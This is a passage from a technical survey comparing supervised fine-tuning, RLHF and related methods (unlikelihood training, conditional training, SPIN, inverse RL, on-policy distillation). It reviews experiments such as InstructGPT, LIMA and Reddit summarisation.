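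The mathematics experiments give the rival explanation more support. Checking a final answer against a stored one takes almost no skill, though producing it may take pages of reasoning. RAFT++ used this check on the model's own samples and nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy without any negative updates.

Judging solutions can be hard, even in mathematics. Le Roux and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to judge solutions to MATH problems written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Its verdicts were correct 32.6 percent of the time and unreadable 34.2 percent of the time, so about half of its readable verdicts were right. After training with TOPR on 480,000 examples, it was right 70.9 percent of the time, and almost all its verdicts were readable.

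They then used the verdicts to weight a vote among 32 solutions to each problem. An unweighted vote gave the correct answer 55.5 percent of the time. The untrained judge raised this to 56.7 percent and the trained one to 61.5 percent. A learned judge can therefore add information, but how much depends on how well it judges. If judging a long scientific argument takes as much skill as writing one, the rival explanation predicts that RLHF will have a much smaller advantage in writing such arguments than in solving problems whose answers a program can check.

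## Ways to penalise bad outputs without human comparisons

The experiments above all used some way to score the model's responses, such as a reward formula or an answer key, but demonstrations come without scores. Rejection sampling and training a model to abstain both keep the ordinary imitation loss, but they still require a check on each of the model's answers. Researchers have tried other additions to imitation, none of which requires a person to compare two responses. These methods differ in which outputs they treat as bad, and therefore in which outputs they make less likely.

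| Method | What it adds to imitation | What marks an output as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | A penalty on listed tokens or responses | A rule or a classifier |
| Conditional training | A label on each piece of text | A classifier or a checking program |
| Self-play fine-tuning | The model's own responses, as negatives | The fact that the model wrote it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A reward learned from demonstrations | The fact that the model wrote it |
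| On-policy distillation | A second model's probabilities for the model's own tokens | A low probability under the second model |

### Penalising listed tokens

The most direct addition is a list of tokens that the model should not produce at a given position. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used such lists to stop language models from repeating themselves. Their loss at one position is

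$$\ell = -\log p_a - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log(1 - p_c)$$

where $a$ is the token in the training text, $C$ is the list and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a listed token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty fades as the token becomes rare, so it doesn't keep growing without limit like the negative terms that TOPR was designed to control.

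With a single listed token $c$, one step of size 1 lowers its logit by $(1+\alpha)\,p_c$. Every token $v$ that is neither listed nor demonstrated changes by

$$-p_v + \alpha\, p_v\, \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

so these tokens fall by less than under imitation alone. With $\alpha = 1$ they even rise if the listed token has more than half of the probability.

In the four-response example, suppose A is the demonstration and a list names C, the confident error. One step changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.664, 0.137, 0.126 and 0.073. The odds of B, the valid paraphrase, against C rise from 0.67 to 1.08, whereas imitation alone raised them only to 0.74. Listing C is enough to separate B from C almost as well as the DPO step did.

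In one version, Welleck and colleagues filled the list with every word that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. This is crude, because people repeat themselves too. In the Wikipedia articles the researchers used, 49 percent of words had already appeared among the previous 128, compared with 62 percent of the model's predictions. In another version, the model wrote a 100-word continuation of a passage, and the program penalised every word that belonged to a repeated phrase.

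They trained a 16-layer model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue 50-word passages, always choosing the most probable next word. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that repeated an earlier one. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average imitation loss per word, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
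| Penalty on words from the preceding text | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on repeats in the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

The model in the third row repeats itself less than a third as often as the one trained by imitation, yet their perplexities are almost equal. The imitation loss therefore barely reflects repetition, even though repetition made up nearly half of the imitation-trained model's output. The repetition appears when the model continues its own text, which the imitation loss never covers. Training with a penalty on that text took only 1,500 updates. In an evaluation that played no part in training, crowdworkers preferred continuations from the model with both penalties to those from the imitation-only model 82 percent of the time.

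A simple program can detect repetition, but not harmful advice. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) instead used a classifier in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*. They fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions, collected the models' answers to toxic prompts, and kept 1,000 answers that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful. They then ran SFT again from the base model, with a penalty on these answers.

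One of their penalties is $-\log(1 - P(y))$, which is unlikelihood training applied to a whole response $y$. The other takes meaning into account. It averages the model's internal representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and moves this average away from the representation of the harmful token. Synonyms of the harmful word should then become less likely too.

Both penalties reduced the harmfulness scores of Llama 7B's answers to 518 toxic prompts to nearly safe levels, and results were similar for three other models. The penalty based on meaning needed fewer harmful examples, about one for every 200 ordinary ones, and reduced the quality of other answers less. Lu and colleagues also found that safe answers to toxic prompts in the training data did not cause models to refuse harmless requests that merely look toxic. A penalty on harmful answers can evidently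 also make good answers to similar questions less likely, even when there are no refusals to imitate.

### Labelling text as good or bad

Conditional training labels text as good or bad instead of using a penalty term. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence or line of code in a pre-training set and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained the model on all the text, including the markers, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. To get good text from the trained model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

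If $q(y)$ is the share of the training text made up by a sentence $y$, a perfect imitator that sees the "good" marker produces that sentence with probability

$$q(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{q(y)\; q(\text{good} \mid y)}{q(\text{good})}$$

Suppose that insults make up 1 percent of sentences, and that the classifier marks 90 percent of insults and 5 percent of all sentences as bad. After the "good" marker, the probability of an insult is $0.01 \times 0.1 / 0.95$, or about 0.1 percent. Sentences that the classifier always accepts keep their proportions relative to one another, so a valid but unusual sentence among them does not become less likely.

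In theory, deleting the bad sentences and imitating the rest would give exactly the same probabilities as conditional training with the marker for good text. But filtering discards any facts and grammar the model could learn from the bad text, while conditional training keeps them. Conditional training also shows the model what distinguishes good text from bad, because the right prediction depends on the marker.

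Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They tested three kinds of bad text: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's official style guide. A classifier scored toxicity, and detection programs found personal information and style violations. For the filtering method, they removed whole documents with poor average scores and trained on the rest several times to reach 3.3 billion tokens.

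Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also produced the least personal information, while filtering did best on Python style. But on personal information and Python, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model. However, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering matched ordinary pre-training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem, while conditional training did worse.

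The same experiment included unlikelihood training, with whole sentences as the negative examples. It reduced toxicity substantially but had little effect on the other two problems, and the less toxic model became much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. At least in models of this size, adding a label worked more reliably than adding a penalty.

Labels also worked better when they were present from the start. When Korbak and colleagues used conditional training throughout, the final score was 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character. It was 0.0018 when they used ordinary pre-training for the first half of the data and added labels only in the second half.

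The programs that labelled the training text also scored the results, so bad text that they miss would count as good in both training and evaluation. Conditional training also leaves the model able to write bad text, since it has learned to produce it after the "bad" marker. When another language model searched for prompts that provoke bad output, every method's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds, although conditional training still scored much better than ordinary pre-training on toxicity and personal information.

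### The model's own responses as negatives

A developer who has only demonstrations, and no classifier, can still obtain negatives by letting the model answer the same prompts. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, called their version SPIN. It starts from an SFT model and proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current model $p_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt in the SFT data, and training minimises

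$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{p(y)}{p_t(y)} - \lambda \log \frac{p(y')}{p_t(y')} \right)$$

where $y$ is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The demonstration is always the chosen response and the model's own is always the rejected one, even when the model's response is better.

If the model is flexible enough, one complete round leads to

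$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y) \left( \frac{q(y)}{p_t(y)} \right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $q$ is the demonstrators' distribution. A response loses out if the model writes it more often than the demonstrators do. The example below uses invented demonstrators and $\lambda = 2$.

| Response | Model before | Demonstrators | Model after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.622 |
| B, valid paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.110 |
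| C, confident error | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.078 |

The valid paraphrase loses 45 percent of its probability and the error only 37 percent, because the model overused the paraphrase by a larger factor. If the demonstrators had made the error more often than the model did, the round would have made the error more likely. SPIN therefore lowers the probability of outputs that the model produces more often than the demonstrators do, whether or not they are errors.

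Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training rounds stop changing the model only when its distribution equals the demonstrators'. SFT has the same ideal endpoint, so any advantage of SPIN must come from how training approaches that endpoint. Because SPIN samples from the model, it can find outputs that demonstrators would never write and lower their probability directly, unless those outputs are too rare to appear in the samples.

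Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI models. Using 50,000 of the same prompts, they raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. In one example, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model gave exact percentages that were probably invented. After one round of SPIN, it described the options without figures, as the demonstration did.

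Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a model trained from the same starting point using DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. SPIN roughly matched that model after one round and beat it after two. When the demonstrations come from a much stronger writer than the model, most differences between the two are faults in the model's responses, so judging individual responses may add little. This is less likely to hold as the model improves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how good the method can make the model.

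### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning arrives at a similar method from a different starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that a given reward favours, while the inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for a reward $r$ whose ideal KL-penalised model would make the demonstrations as likely as possible. With $\tilde y$ for a response sampled from the current model, the reward's parameters move in the direction

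$$\frac{1}{\beta} \big[ \nabla r(y) - \nabla r(\tilde y) \big]$$

so the reward rises on the demonstration and falls on the model's own response. Training then alternates between improving the reward and adjusting the language model to it.

In one example, three responses start out equally likely, but only one appears as a demonstration. SFT eventually gives that response all the probability. If the reward can only range from 0 to 2 and $\beta = 1$, the inverse method gives it 79 percent and leaves about 11 percent for each of the others. This preserves some probability for responses that the data happen to omit, but a harmful response keeps the same share as a harmless one.

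Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF and measured the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses to new prompts. The rejected responses were more probable after SFT, but the chosen ones were more probable after either of two inverse methods, even though no method trained on rejected responses. The rejected responses may have resembled the model's own responses more closely than the chosen ones did, in which case penalising the model's own responses would also make the rejected ones less probable. Human comparisons still had an indirect effect, because a reward model trained on them had picked the 10,000 best responses for the training set.

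The simpler of the two methods has no separate reward model. It replaces the reward with the log-probability ratio used in DPO, and the update becomes

$$\nabla \log p(y) - \nabla \log p(\tilde y)$$

If $\tilde y$ is a fresh sample from the current model, the second term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. On average, the update is then identical to SFT, even though it looks like imitation plus a penalty on the model's own responses. The first update in every round of SPIN is also identical to SFT on average.

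The practical methods do differ from SFT because they reuse each set of samples for many updates. As the model changes, the samples come from an older version of it, so the penalty no longer averages to zero and pushes the model away from that version. Both methods also pass the difference through a logistic function, which gives more weight to pairs in which the model still favours its own response. Their gains over SFT must come from differences like these and from the effects of limited samples, and the theory behind the methods gives little indication of how large such effects should be.

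The measured gains vary as well. Li and colleagues ran SPIN, which is a special case of their simpler method, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Two rounds raised the model's average benchmark score from 59.48 to 61.02, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with the roughly 4 points Chen and colleagues had reported. Their own version, which draws new samples more often, reached 61.03 at best. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 after SFT. Penalising a model's own responses probably helps, but how much depends a good deal on the details of training and evaluation.

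### A teacher that scores the student's tokens

A set of demonstrations contains what the demonstrator wrote. It doesn't contain how likely the demonstrator would have been to write the model's response, which is what the reverse KL divergence requires:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

When a model gives 1 percent of its probability to outputs that demonstrators never produce, this adds 0.01 nats to the forward KL divergence that SFT minimises, whatever those outputs are. Under the reverse divergence, the penalty depends on how improbable the output is for the demonstrator. If a model gives 1 percent of its probability to a response that the demonstrator would write once in a million times, that response contributes 0.09 nats. If the demonstrator would write it once in a trillion times, it contributes 0.23 nats, and if the demonstrator would never write it,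 the divergence is infinite.

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how to estimate the missing quantity with a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's responses. When it sees equal numbers of both, a perfect classifier gives a response the probability

$$D(y) = \frac{q(y)}{q(y) + p(y)}$$

of being a demonstration, and $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ equals $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$. A response with a 10 percent chance of being a demonstration therefore gets a reward of $-2.2$. As in SPIN, the score measures only resemblance to the demonstrator.

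On-policy distillation avoids the estimate by using another language model, the teacher, as the demonstrator. The model in training, called the student, writes a response, and the teacher computes how probable each of its tokens was. In the form given by Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$R_t = \log \pi^*(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

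where $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student, both given the same prompt and the same preceding tokens. If the student wrote "Lyon" with a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the reward is $-4.6$. A policy-gradient update then makes the token less likely. The average reward at a position is minus the reverse KL divergence there.

The next table shows the method applied to the four responses, with an invented teacher and each response treated as a single token. For comparison, it also shows one step of SFT on the teacher's responses, averaged over what the teacher might write.

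| | Student before | Teacher | After SFT on the teacher's responses | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.400 | 0.60 | 0.470 | 0.567 |
| B, valid paraphrase | 0.200 | 0.35 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| C, confident error | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0.120 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.091 | 0.085 |
| Odds of B against C | 0.67 | 35 | 1.04 | 1.90 |

Both methods separate the paraphrase from the error because the teacher does. On-policy distillation does so faster here because the error is common and the reverse divergence penalises common mistakes strongly. It also trains on the student's own text, so the teacher can correct what the student writes after a mistake, much as the expert does in DAgger. But if the teacher made the same error, the student would learn it, and if the teacher rarely used the paraphrase, the student would learn to avoid it.

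If the teacher has been through RLHF, human comparisons have already shaped the probabilities the student learns from, so the student benefits from those comparisons without needing new ones. In MiMo-V2-Flash and the other 2026 models that merge specialists in this way, the teachers have already been through heavy reinforcement learning, so much of the information about bad answers comes from that earlier training.

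### Responses from a weaker model

Hwang and colleagues argue that on-policy distillation lacks a negative signal, since the teacher gives the student a target to move towards but nothing to move away from. This resembles the usual claim about SFT and is similarly ambiguous, because the method does lower the probability of particular tokens, as they acknowledge. Its limitation is that the teacher scores only tokens that the student writes, so mistakes that the student rarely makes receive little correction.

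Their remedy is to let a weaker model write some or all of the responses. The teacher's probabilities still determine the reward, so tokens that the teacher approves of can gain even when the weaker model wrote them. Writing $\pi_n$ for the weaker model, the average reward on its tokens at a given position is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

This is negative whenever the weaker model's predictions are closer to the student's than to the teacher's. Hwang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because the weaker model they choose performs worse than the student.

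In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the weaker model had 0.6 billion parameters. The training questions covered mathematics, science and code. In the run shown below, the weaker model wrote all the responses.

| Average benchmark score | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 35.7 | 12.3 | 30.8 |
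| On-policy distillation | 48.3 | 27.2 | 37.2 |
| With the weaker model's responses | 56.3 | 31.1 | 41.5 |

The result is surprising, because this version is no longer on-policy at all, and fresh samples from the model in training usually help. The loss offers a partial explanation. When the student writes none of the text, the update is exactly the gradient step that reduces

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \big( \log \pi^*(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t) \big)^2$$

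averaged over the weaker model's tokens. The student is learning to give each of these tokens the teacher's probability. If the student gives a wrong token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the push is downward until the student also reaches 0.02, and then it stops. The negative signal thus has a floor, which makes fixed responses much safer to use than in plain REINFORCE.

Poor text alone doesn't explain the gains. In a test where the student reasons at length before answering, on-policy distillation averaged 42.9 across four sets of benchmark results, and using the weaker model's responses raised this to 46.3. Instructing the student to answer at an elementary-school level gave 43.9, and disabling three of the student's layers while it wrote gave 42.1. Using responses from models stronger than the student gave worse results than ordinary on-policy distillation.

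When Hwang and colleagues averaged over all 13 benchmarks in this longer reasoning mode, the gains were much smaller, at 2.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 1.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. With a student from Google's Gemma 4 family, the method improved on ordinary distillation in all three subjects, but both methods left the student worse at code than before training. All of these tests measure reasoning, where the weaker model's typical faults are mistakes. A small model isn't necessarily more harmful than a large one, so its responses may be of little help in identifying the harmful outputs a developer most wants to make rare.

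## Comparisons of finished supervised and RLHF models

The evidence most often cited for RLHF is simpler than these controlled experiments. Labellers compare responses from a finished RLHF model and a supervised one, and prefer the RLHF model's. This measures the gain from the whole procedure, but it can't show how much of that gain comes from the negative signal, because the two models also differ in the other ways described earlier.

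A win rate doesn't measure how often a model gives bad answers. Suppose a supervised model gives a terrible answer 10 percent of the time and an acceptable one otherwise. A second model that always gives acceptable answers would win 55 percent of comparisons against it, counting ties as half. A third model that also gives terrible answers 10 percent of the time, but good answers otherwise, would win about 90 percent of comparisons against the supervised model.

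### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Their supervised models learned to imitate about 117,000 of these summaries. To make the feedback models, they trained the supervised models further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time. They would prefer a perfect imitator's summaries half the time, because nobody could tell them from the users'. The supervised model came fairly close to that level and the feedback model passed it, which suggests that the comparisons contained information about quality that the demonstrations lacked. Fifty percent isn't a strict limit for imitation,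 though, because all the models wrote by choosing the most probable token at each step, which can filter out individual users' slips.

In one post, a 20-year-old is about to go on his first ever date, at the beach. The supervised model's summary covers his date with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary adds that it is his first date, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous. The supervised summary leaves more out, though it is hardly a bad output. This was typical, since the feedback models improved most at covering important information. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters got the top score for overall quality, 7 out of 7, on 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the summaries users wrote themselves.

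The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the users' about 65 percent of the time. A developer could presumably have closed some of the gap due to length without any comparisons, by asking a supervised model for longer summaries.

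Another result from the same experiments bears more directly on the claim about imitation. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the feedback models and checked how often people preferred the one to which the supervised model gave the higher probability. They did so at most half the time, which is no better than chance. Larger supervised models were not reliably better, while the reward models scored the preferred summary higher 62 percent of the time. So once summaries are reasonably good, the probabilities learned by imitation are almost no help in judging which is better. Length may also account for part of this, because a longer text usually has a lower total probability.

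The reward model was useful even without reinforcement learning. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues generated several summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They did the same with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. The difference came entirely from the scoring method, since the test involved no training and so no updates that could have lowered the probability of any output.

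It's also unclear how the supervised models would have compared if the same money had been spent on demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues say this expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for a fairer supervised baseline, so the supervised models had to learn from whatever Reddit users had written.

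### InstructGPT and its supervised baseline

The most quoted figures for InstructGPT compare it with GPT-3, the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

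These gaps combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. SFT alone may have halved the rate of invention, or reduced it even further before RLHF partly reversed the reduction, although the improvement is sometimes credited to human feedback. Measuring what RLHF added requires comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model it started from. The table gives each model's win rate against that 175-billion-parameter SFT model. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks with instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

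| Model | Training after the base model | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with T0 | Imitation | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 with FLAN | Imitation | 29.8% |
| SFT model | Imitation | 50% by definition |
| InstructGPT | Imitation, then RLHF | 73.4% |

Labellers clearly judged the model to be better after RLHF. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the gain wasn't limited to one group's tastes. Ouyang and colleagues had also chosen the SFT baseline carefully, using the version that the reward model scored highest.

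But the first two rows show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the RLHF model's win rate of 73.4 percent against the SFT model corresponds to a lead of 1.02. The SFT model leads the FLAN model by 0.86 and the T0 model by 1.00. Replacing a million examples of textbook tasks with fewer than 13,000 demonstrations written for the purpose therefore improved the model about as much as RLHF did, although neither kind of demonstration included a negative signal.

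RLHF also used much more computing power than SFT. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model and 4.9 for the SFT model, compared with 3,640 for pre-training. Some of the extra computation preserved the model's general abilities. Reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard tests, so the team mixed in further updates on pre-training text. These updates are a form of imitation, and they made little difference to the labellers' preferences.

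Much of the gain from RLHF probably came from better versions of answers that were already acceptable. If RLHF had replaced only clearly bad answers and left the others as they were, about 47 percent of the SFT model's answers would have to have been clearly bad to produce a win rate of 73.4 percent, which seems too high.

Results on toxic language show even more clearly that the model people prefer doesn't always produce fewer bad outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had several models continue prompts from a toxicity benchmark. Labellers rated the SFT model's continuations as the least toxic, but they also liked them least and thought they fit the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may have written very short or degenerate text. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language and about as toxic when it didn't. When the prompt asked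 for toxic language, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did.

This makes sense because the labellers put helpfulness first during training, so a response that followed a nasty instruction well could beat one that ignored it. Training then penalised the failure to follow instructions. Whether RLHF makes toxic text rarer depends on what the judge marks down.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a different approach, in which Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety model was trained on Meta's own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up a tenth of the mixture. Both reward models started from versions of the chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they were judging. Meta aimed to capture preferences among Llama 2-Chat's own responses, not among responses in general. This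 makes sense if the feedback is meant to correct a particular model's mistakes, and it means that a developer can't expect the same benefit from reusing a reward model built for another model.

### A model with a thousand demonstrations

The best-known case for imitation alone is *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"; Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *LIMA* fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, using the ordinary SFT loss and no reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models.

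| Compared with | Share of prompts where LIMA was preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude, in its April 2023 version | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

The shares include ties, so the first two rows mean that crowdworkers preferred GPT-4 and Claude to LIMA in most cases. Still, LIMA, which was trained without any comparisons, did better than both DaVinci003 and the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca.

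Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that further training only teaches it which format and style to use with users. If this is right, the base model can already produce good answers and a few demonstrations are enough to bring them out, so a negative signal might help but would not be necessary.

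LIMA can't establish that SFT is better than RLHF, for much the same reason that InstructGPT can't establish what the negative signal does. LIMA and DaVinci003 come from different companies, and they differ in both their base models and their training prompts. If LIMA's base model was stronger, that could completely hide the benefit of RLHF.

LIMA's training data also reflected a good deal of human judgement. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to questions. Zhou and colleagues took only the top answer to each question, and only if it had a score of at least 10. Another 150 were popular stories from Reddit. So people had already chosen more than half the examples over other responses, and the training set left out the responses they rejected. This resembles rejection sampling, except that people wrote the candidates.

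Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of this selection by training a smaller LLaMA model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, once with their filters for quality and style and once without. ChatGPT graded the filtered version's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. Both versions were trained with the same loss function, so information about which answers are better can help a model even when it enters only through the choice of demonstrations.

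People also selected the model itself. Zhou and colleagues found that the imitation loss on held-out text did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, and Ouyang's team had found the same with InstructGPT. Zhou's team therefore picked a version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside. When they generated answers for the evaluation, they also lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared, much as unlikelihood training does during training. These interventions are small, but each needs a person or a rule to identify bad outputs.

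Safety was LIMA's weak point. Its training set contained 13 harmful or dubious requests with partial or full refusals, and LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. This result shows that a model can give polished, well-liked answers to ordinary prompts and still give harmful answers fairly often to others. It doesn't show that imitation fails at safety in general, because 13 examples can hardly cover the ways people ask for harmful things.

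Later work has questioned whether such preference judgements measure the right thing. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging instructions, more often preferred the LIMA-style model's answers to test problems, although many of them were wrong. A finished model can therefore have a high win rate while often giving well-written but wrong answers, and RLHF that used such a judge's comparisons would reward those answers.

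*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) partly supports the hypothesis. Much of the difference between base models and chat models does seem to lie in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, which developers can influence with short prompts or carefully selected data. But the paper's own results suggest that the ability to reason is less superficial. Lambert discusses the many attempts after ChatGPT to replace RLHF with a little instruction tuning. He thinks later research repeatedly showed that developers who want the best performance can't easily do without RLHF and related methods. His conclusion is about these methods as a whole, so it doesn't establish which part of them is indispensable.

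### Whether data selection explains the difference

More recent comparisons tend to use tasks with checkable answers, so a judge's taste in style doesn't affect the results. A common finding is that models trained by SFT do very well on test questions like their training data but worse on unfamiliar ones, while models trained by reinforcement learning generalise better.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that much of this advantage comes from the examples each method learns from. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they studied, in effect drops prompts on which the model's answers are all wrong or all right, so it learns only from prompts of medium difficulty. SFT learns from every demonstration, including those for prompts that the model always gets wrong.

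To test this, Lu and colleagues used two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The model answered each training prompt eight times. They called a prompt easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard prompts, with the correct answers as demonstrations in every set.

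Training the larger version on hard photographs raised its accuracy at naming objects in similar photographs from 78.3 to 85.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects from 57.3 to 43.3 percent. Training on medium examples raised accuracy on the photographs about as much, to 85.5 percent, and slightly raised accuracy on the artistic versions. The harm came from demonstrations that were correct but very different from what the model would have answered.

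The main comparison used the full training sets. It measured generalisation with two sets of unusual images and two tests of finding an object in an image from a description. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Training | Penalises wrong answers | Familiar photographs | Average of four unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | No | 93.7% | 57.6% |
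| GRPO | Yes | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | No | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | No | 91.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper gives 62.1 percent for the last average, but the four scores it reports average 61.1.)

Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake GRPO on the unfamiliar tests, even though SFT penalised no wrong answers. Only 13.5 percent of the full set was hard. Even when hard examples made up 5 percent of the data, accuracy on the artistic images was 3.7 points lower than with none. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients, as expected from the imitation loss, whose gradient for a demonstrated token grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks.

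This result agrees with Gekhman's experiments, in which long training on correct answers about facts the model did not know damaged its performance elsewhere. The agreement is more persuasive because the two results involve different kinds of model and different tasks.

In these experiments, data selection explains most or all of reinforcement learning's advantage in generalisation. However, Lu and colleagues had to know which of the model's own answers were wrong in order to sort the examples, so their filter used information about failures to decide what to imitate. The result is therefore evidence against the need for negative updates, but hardly any evidence against the need for feedback.

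They also tried the method on reasoning problems, using correctness-checked solutions from a large model, GLM-4.5, as demonstrations. They compared it with rejection sampling, in which the model imitated only its own correct solutions, and with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling averaged 53.2 percent on six benchmarks and GRPO 53.1. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.6 and 48.1. Both methods check the model's own answers, and GRPO differs mainly in penalizing the wrong ones. The penalties made almost no difference, in line with what Xiong's team found with rejection sampling. SFT on the larger model's solutions did slightly better than either method, and SFT on those of medium difficulty did best.

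The evidence covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, and most runs trained only a small set of added parameters. In a few runs that trained all the parameters, ordinary SFT did far worse on the artistic images, and GRPO and SFT on medium examples both beat it by 10 to 18 points. Dropping hard examples also has a drawback, because a model can't learn from examples left out of its training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ReLIFT that instead alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on the hardest questions, to give the model abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not.

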